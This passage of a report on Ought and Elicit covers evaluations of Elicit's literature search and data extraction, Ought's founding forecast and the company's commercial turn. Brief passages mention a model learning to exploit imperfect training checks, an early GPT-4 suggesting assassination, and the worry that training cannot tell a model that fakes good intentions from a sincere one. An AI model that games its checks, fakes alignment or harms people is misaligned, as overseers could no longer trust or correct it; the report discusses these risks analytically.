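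These checks are a partial retreat from Ought's early approach. Byun told The Cognitive Revolution that one lesson from ICE was that checking every step of a long piece of work in order is slow, because it means repeating the work. Both founders now put more hope in checking the finished work. Stuhlmüller compared this to checking a formal proof, which anyone can do without knowing how the mathematician found it. He considered the equivalent for less exact subjects very underdeveloped.

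Elicit is also trying to have agents record what they learn in a form that people can inspect. Stuhlmüller used Elicit to gather research for a friend with cancer and still had about 5,000 papers after filtering, which he thought was too many for a model to reason about coherently at once. An agent could instead build a diagram of how a treatment works, or a spreadsheet of a company's forecasts, and revise it with each new source. Stuhlmüller said Elicit had not solved the problem of keeping several such diagrams or spreadsheets consistent with each other.

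These checks don't fully replace a test of the answer, because an answer can be consistent and well sourced but still wrong. Stuhlmüller thought partial checks were good enough to find mistakes in an already trained model. He was more doubtful about using them as a reward in training, since the model would learn to exploit whatever the checks missed.

### How well Elicit finds papers

The most detailed independent test of Elicit's search had unflattering results. For *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (2025), Lau and Golder entered the questions from four published reviews into the paid Elicit Pro in February and March 2025. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of relevant studies that a search finds, and precision is the share of its results that are relevant.

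| Review topic | Elicit sensitivity | Original sensitivity | Elicit precision | Original precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harms of vaping | 27.6% | 96.6% | 42.1% | 14.7% |
| Physical activity | 25.5% | 98.0% | 43.3% | 1.0% |
| Fertility treatment | 69.2% | 92.3% | 46.2% | 13.8% |
| Breast reconstruction | 35.6% | 91.1% | 35.6% | 0.7% |
| Average | 39.5% | 94.5% | 41.8% | 7.6% |

The comparison makes both Elicit and the original searches look better than they were, in different ways. The list of relevant studies consisted of everything in the original reviews plus 11 studies that only Elicit had found. Studies that both missed were not counted, which makes the original searches look nearly complete. Elicit's precision was measured after it had screened its results, while the original searches' precision was measured before screening. Elicit began each review with 500 papers, about 6%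 of which were relevant by Lau and Golder's counts, so its precision before screening was no better than that of the original searches.

The same counts show that the 500 papers included, on average, only about 56% of the relevant studies, so better screening couldn't have found the rest. Most of the missing studies (76 of 91) were in Semantic Scholar, the database Elicit searched. Elicit also made mistakes in screening. For the review of physical activity, it accepted nine papers published before 2015 despite an explicit instruction to exclude them.

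These searches predate most of the redesign. In May 2026 Elicit announced 95% search recall across 994 reviews from Cochrane, a publisher of medical evidence reviews. Elicit had found 69% and 36% of the relevant studies for the two Cochrane reviews among Lau and Golder's four. The product has probably improved a lot, but no independent test has confirmed a figure near 95%.

Later in 2026 Elicit compared its search with four web search services on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions for which experts had picked out relevant papers. Across 5,486 questions, Elicit's first 50 results contained an average of 60.3% of those papers, against 40.3% for Exa, the only competitor that returned enough results to be scored at that depth. In the first ten results, Elicit's lead over Perplexity was much smaller, at 39.1% to 35.7%. Elicit's advantage at 50 results would matter more to someone gathering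 all the evidence than to someone who wants a few good papers.

### How well it extracts data

Elicit does better when researchers already have the papers and want information from them. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025) tested it on 30 articles in July 2024 for *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*. They counted 83 of its 90 extractions as correct, including three that lacked one data point. Four contained invented or otherwise wrong values. Elicit got every study design right but only 77% of the items specific to each review, which reviewers need most. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, did about as well overall, so the test gives no sign that Elicit's specialised design made extraction more accurate.

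In August and September 2024, Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues compared Elicit with human summaries of 20 trials (*Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, 2025). Elicit gave the same information in 20.7% of cases and more in 29.3%. It left out something important in 45.7%, and its answer differed from the human one or was wrong in 4.3%. It always described the study design in more detail than the human reviewers did, but its answer on the effects of the treatment was incomplete for 19 of the 20 trials.

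In *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews*, Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues, researchers in ecology and related fields, tested whether Elicit's answers stay the same. They wrote instructions for 90 items and revised each up to five times. For 70 of them, Elicit eventually got at least seven of eight articles right, though accuracy tended to drop on new articles. When colleagues repeated the extraction from other accounts, 90% of the values matched, but only 46% of the supporting quotes and 30% of the stated reasons did. Elicit changed its default settings in May 2025. When the team reran everything in June, 77% of the values matched the earlier ones and none of the reasons did.

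Two different quotes can support the same answer, so this doesn't mean the reasons were wrong. But it is awkward for a product built on checking the process, because the stated reasons a reader checks may be different on the next run.

A more recent user had fewer problems. *Effects of Low-Carbohydrate and Ketogenic Diets on Anaerobic Performance in Competitive Athletes*, a 2026 review, used Elicit for first drafts in September and October 2025. It reports discrepancies with human extraction in 3 of 15 studies, affecting about 0.9% of all data fields. This was a check on one project, not a designed evaluation.

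All these studies measure whether Elicit finds the right papers or extracts the right facts from them, not whether people make better decisions with it. In August 2026 Elicit published BioDecisionBench, its own benchmark of reasoning about drug development, and reported that its research agent did best. Even a good independent benchmark of this kind would score only the agent's answers. To find out whether Elicit improves its users' decisions, someone would have to compare the decisions people make with and without it.

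## What the project taught about steering AI progress

### Did the founding forecast hold?

Stuhlmüller founded Ought on the forecast that machine learning would improve fastest at tasks with quick, clear results and that careful thinking would fall behind. In April 2026 he told Elicit's investors that AI was still far stronger where answers are easy to check, as he had expected based on the 2017 mission statement. An agent that suspects a security hole can try to break in through it, and an agent that copies an existing program can compare the two programs' outputs, but there is no similar check for a business strategy. Stuhlmüller noted that Claude Mythos, a new Anthropic model, made up far fewer facts than earlier models but was still weak at telling correlation from causation and at judging which plans would work in practice. He expected the next generation to be somewhat better at this,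 "but not radically better".

Mathematics fits the forecast well. Software can check every line of a formal proof, and by late 2026 AI had proved theorems that mathematicians had been stuck on for decades. Tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, fit it too. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify. They did much worse on tasks that needed strategic judgment or a sense of what an adversary would do. In its November evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step up from an earlier one, but only "on verifiable tasks".

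Other results from November suggest the gap may not last. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that models were also improving on METR's hard-to-score tasks. One task was to design a new test of AI systems, which METR's researchers then judged. According to a news summary, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR rated models "clearly below the bar" on this task a year earlier and newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". But METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed tests useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

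So the gap still exists, but models are improving at both kinds of task. It's hard to tell whether the gap is closing, because nobody measures both kinds on the same scale. For the more verifiable tasks in its original set, METR found that the length of task models could complete doubled every four months, as Newsroom America reports. For designing tests, it has only a few judgments of whether models meet a given standard. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* has a similar limitation. It found that progress sped up around 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but warned that progress on tasks that are harder to verify may not have sped up as much, and called for benchmarks outside programming and mathematics. Ought's forecast is difficult to refute because the lack of feedback that makes it hard to train models on a task also makes it hard to measure their progress.

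In 2017, Ought was right about which tasks AI would lag on, but too pessimistic about how much machines would help with them. It had named the shortage of recorded thinking as an obstacle, while allowing that a method that learned from ordinary text would get around it. Language models did that, and Elicit now runs on them. The other obstacle, that results come too late to learn from, remains. Stuhlmüller told The Cognitive Revolution that Elicit had redone the computational experiments from one of his old workshop papers in about ten minutes, but that he found models "surprisingly useless" for planning his company's strategy, even with access to his email and messages.

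### Do better reasoning tools favour safety?

Even if AI for reasoning lags behind, speeding it up makes the world safer only if the people who reduce risks benefit more than those who create them. In 2022, critics doubted this and asked about careless companies, armies and faster AI research.

The military question came up again that August, when Ought answered questions on the EA Forum. Someone asked whether people could also use good reasoning to plan military robots. Ought replied that every tool has some use outside its main purpose, but is unlikely to be as useful there as a tool made for the job. This reply suits a chess program better than a reasoning tool. As the questioner pointed out, high-quality reasoning is close to general problem-solving, so planning a weapon hardly counts as a use outside its main purpose.

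Ought agreed that misuse was a concern, but thought it was easier to address than alignment because people already deal with similar problems. It could monitor and restrict use of Elicit, and use Elicit itself to reason about whether something was misuse. These measures may work for Ought's own customers, but they don't prevent misuse of a rival product that copies the method. The earlier commenter on Ought's plans had thought such copying would be relatively easy.

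Another questioner worried that better literature search would make it easier for people to find support for what they already believe. For people who do this by accident, Ought pointed to a feature that looked for papers with different conclusions, and to its decision not to rank papers higher for being cited often. It gave no data on whether these changed what anyone believed. It also said, without evidence, that professional researchers were "relatively immune" to accidental one-sidedness because they care about careful reasoning. It conceded that Elicit might give people who look for one-sided evidence on purpose a slight advantage for a while, but expected other search tools to serve them just as well later.

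Ought's reply about AI research has held up better. Ought thought it would be surprising if Elicit sped up AI capabilities much compared with organisations that were explicitly trying to. By late 2026, the tools that mattered most for speeding up capabilities were the coding agents that AI companies build and use themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much these agents speed up its own research, and Newsroom America mentions a METR study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. But Ought had also argued that Elicit's harm and benefit would grow together. By that reasoning, if Elicit barely affected AI capabilities, it probably did little for safety research.

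Ought had two other reasons to expect a net reduction in risk, and events have weakened both. It hoped to shift machine learning towards systems that are easier to align. Instead, developers train the leading models mostly on outcomes, and Elicit builds on those models. Ought also planned to focus on safety researchers, but in 2026 Byun said that academics were Elicit's largest group of users and that pharmaceutical companies were a growing part of its business.

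To its credit, Ought called all this its "current guess" and said it would study Elicit's effects and change its plans if the costs outweighed the benefits. In August 2022 it reported that more than 45,000 people had tried Elicit, that about 10,000 used it each month, and that users said it saved them one to two hours a week. Those figures are evidence that people found the tool helpful, but they don't show whether it helped safety work more than other work. Ought said it would "probably" run a more formal evaluation eventually, such as a randomised trial.

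### Can a company hold to the mission?

In February 2024, five months after the spin-out, Elicit published an argument for why a company could steer AI progress. It defined an alignment tax as an investment that a company expects to make advanced AI safer but to cost it money over the next 3 to 12 months. An alignment windfall is an investment that improves safety and also raises profits in that period. Elicit argued that start-ups are good at finding ways to make money and are under pressure to drop whatever slows them down. As competition increases, they will try to avoid alignment taxes but will take any windfalls they know about, so people who care about safety should look for windfalls and publicise them. Governments can also use regulation to change which investments are profitable, and public awareness can make safety a selling point, as it did for Volvo's cars.

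Elicit considered itself the best example. Its users stake their reputations on the claims they take from it, so an answer that only sounds plausible doesn't help them. The work that made the system transparent and accurate therefore also made it a product people would buy.

Another example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. An early version of GPT-4 trained only to be helpful once suggested targeted assassination as a way to slow down AI progress, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to train it further. But this example fits badly with Ought's 2022 argument that the danger lies in systems trained end to end on a feedback signal, usually human ratings, because the signal can't distinguish a model with the right intentions from one that fakes them during training. Further training of this kind makes today's model easier to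 sell but could leave that danger in place for a more capable one. Since a windfall depends on what the company expects, a company can sincerely believe it has found one and be wrong about whether it improves safety.

The argument also depends on customers being able to recognise good reasoning. If they can't, the market will reward answers that look well reasoned, just as Ought feared training would. Elicit partly acknowledged this in its April 2026 investor update, writing that hard-to-verify tasks are also harder to verify in a business context because organisations like to buy things with "clean measurable payoffs".

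Ought worried about commercial pressure while it was still a non-profit. It wrote in 2022 that an impressive research result sometimes isn't useful to users, that the most useful features sometimes teach nothing new about alignment, and that a larger model might be the best fix for some product problems. It thought combining research and product had helped overall, but imagined it would "have a harder time making good choices here if we were a for-profit". Ought spun out Elicit about a year later.

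Elicit needed a first market with enough revenue potential and a path to the decisions it ultimately cared about, and it wanted the problems there to be important in themselves. The best fit it found was health economics, the part of a drug company that estimates whether a medicine is worth its cost. Analysts there combine published trials, health records, economic models and indirect comparisons with other treatments. The results are hard to check, and a lot of money depends on them. By April 2026 Elicit had agreements with about 30% of the top 20 pharmaceutical companies.

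In the same update, Stuhlmüller listed this market's drawbacks. The work is "significantly about persuasion", because drug companies use it to convince authorities that a medicine is worthwhile. The field isn't the most central one for managing the arrival of advanced AI. Its questions are also easier than the hardest ones in geopolitics or AI governance because they rest on clinical and insurance data, though he thought this was probably an advantage for a company starting out.

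The admission about persuasion matters most because Ought had wanted AI to help more with planning and decisions than with persuading people. A drug company making its case to a regulator is a fairly benign example. The regulator has experts and can demand evidence, and a tool that links every claim to a source may make the case more honest. But the company that pays for Elicit wants one particular answer. Stuhlmüller proposed helping regulators as well, so that both sides compete to reason better. That would bring the market much closer to the original mission, but only if regulators get tools as good as the companies'.

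Elicit seems to have kept the mission's technical focus on questions whose answers are hard to check, while commercial needs heavily influenced which of those it works on first. This is better than the drift Ought feared, but it means the benefit to AI policy or safety still depends on a later expansion.

### What Elicit adds beside larger companies' agents

That expansion has become riskier because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also sell agents that search, read and write reports. Elicit doesn't train its own foundation models, so it has to improve on what customers can get from the companies that do. Byun told The Cognitive Revolution that, for quick questions, much of Elicit's work was "getting to parity". She said that Elicit was more technical by default and cited vetted sources for every claim, whereas users had to push general models for citations, which were sometimes made up.

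Elicit has a stronger claim to an advantage on large jobs, where it guarantees the process. Stuhlmüller expected that searches meant to show that no contrary study exists would remain difficult for general models for a while, though he was cautious ("we'll see"). Most of the evidence for Elicit's advantage on large jobs comes from Elicit itself. An independent comparison with the large companies' current agents on jobs of this size would be much more informative.

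Byun gave another reason for customers to buy Elicit, one that has little to do with better reasoning. Regulators require drug companies to carry out some reviews in almost exactly the same way, with a lot of specialised software for each step, and no company gains an edge by building that software itself. Selling it may well be the most durable part of the business, since a smarter model doesn't remove the regulations. But this would make Elicit valuable as compliance software, and Ought had hoped for something more ambitious.

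### What later proposals took up and changed

By 2024 other people were working on the same problem under the name "AI for epistemics", meaning AI tools that help people and institutions find out what is true and make good decisions. *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues for improving AI's ability to understand the world relative to its ability to build new technology. This is very close to Ought's founding argument. So is one of the article's reasons for treating the two abilities separately, which is that building technology usually comes with better feedback. But the article doesn't list Ought among previous work, so the resemblance alone is weak evidence that Ought influenced it.

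Forethought was more worried than Ought about wasted effort. It advised against building anything that better models would soon make unnecessary, or that companies already had strong commercial reasons to build. It also thought that automating highly structured literature reviews, such as finding and combining randomised trials of medical treatments, wasn't ambitious enough, because a tool could do this perfectly without speeding up strategic thinking much. Elicit launched a systematic review product at around this time, and better models soon started to make its fixed sequence of steps unnecessary. In 2025 Elicit began replacing those steps with flexible agents, a change Forethought had predicted for forecasting systems.

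Forethought also proposed a way around the late feedback that had troubled Ought. For forecasts about tomorrow's news, AI systems can write the questions, answer them and check the answers the next day, which produces plenty of training data. For forecasts one to twelve months ahead, researchers have less data but can still learn which kinds of reasoning work well. For longer-range forecasts, they have to rely on human judgment, guided by what worked at the shorter range. Researchers could also have a team try to mislead people with subtly bad advice, much as Ought's malicious experts did, to see whether anyone notices.

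Ought had wanted people to judge each step of an argument by whether it looked sound. Forethought would first test which kinds of step lead to accurate forecasts, so it would rely less on the judges' intuitions. The weakness is that what works over months may not work over decades. An argument that works for next year's election may fail for a fifty-year policy. Forethought suggested testing this by having models trained only on old data forecast events that have since happened.

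In early 2025 Elicit helped build the field directly. Stuhlmüller told Austin Chen of Manifund, a charitable funding platform, that he wanted to do more for AI for epistemics, and Chen talked him into a hackathon. About 40 people came, nine projects were judged, and the three winners shared $10,000. Stuhlmüller said in his opening speech that the main challenge was to tell whether a tool really improves people's thinking or is just fun to use. Most of the projects were at too early a stage to tell. One team, which included an Elicit employee, ran its detector of serious errors on 100 published papers, and Chen praised the team for going beyond one or two flattering examples.

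Some of the same people were also involved. Evans, who by then ran Ought, and Lukas Finnveden, who wrote Forethought's 2024 article, both attended the hackathon. Finnveden later gave Stuhlmüller feedback on a talk about the field, as did Cotton-Barratt, who had helped approve Elicit's sale as a member of Ought's board. In the same talk, Stuhlmüller thanked the team at the Future of Life Foundation, a non-profit that has supported many related projects through its AI for Human Reasoning fellowship. These links make it likely that ideas passed between the groups, but they don't show that Ought inspired Forethought's proposals or the fellowship.

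In his October 2025 talk, published by Elicit as *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?* (2025), Stuhlmüller still wanted people's ability to understand and steer the world to grow faster than their ability to change or destroy it. But the projects he described went well beyond research assistants. They included AI-written notes that add context to social media posts, tests of whether a chatbot favours the company that made it, and a mediator that talks to each member of a group separately and helps them agree. He thought people could build many of these tools with existing AI, and said that getting people to use them "might be the most important" task. There might not be much time for this, because in April 2026 he estimated that by around 2030, AI companies would rather lose all their human researchers than all their AIs.

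Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, from 2026, agrees that adoption will become a bottleneck. As AI takes over more of software development, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build strong reasoning tools quickly. It will be harder to get people to trust the right tools, and to know whether a tool leads to the truth on questions whose answers nobody can check. Wide adoption can do harm if people come to rely early on a mediocre or biased tool, which may keep recommending itself and become hard to replace. Forethought still favours getting early versions into use in some areas, because some tool will gain the early lead anyway.

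Forethought also cares who builds the tools, since a company's incentives affect thousands of small design decisions. Ideally the builder would have a lot of money and incentives that match the public good, but Forethought expects few organisations to have both. As a compromise, it suggests that smaller organisations with good incentives test other people's reasoning tools and publish the results, which is cheaper than building their own and would put pressure on the larger companies.
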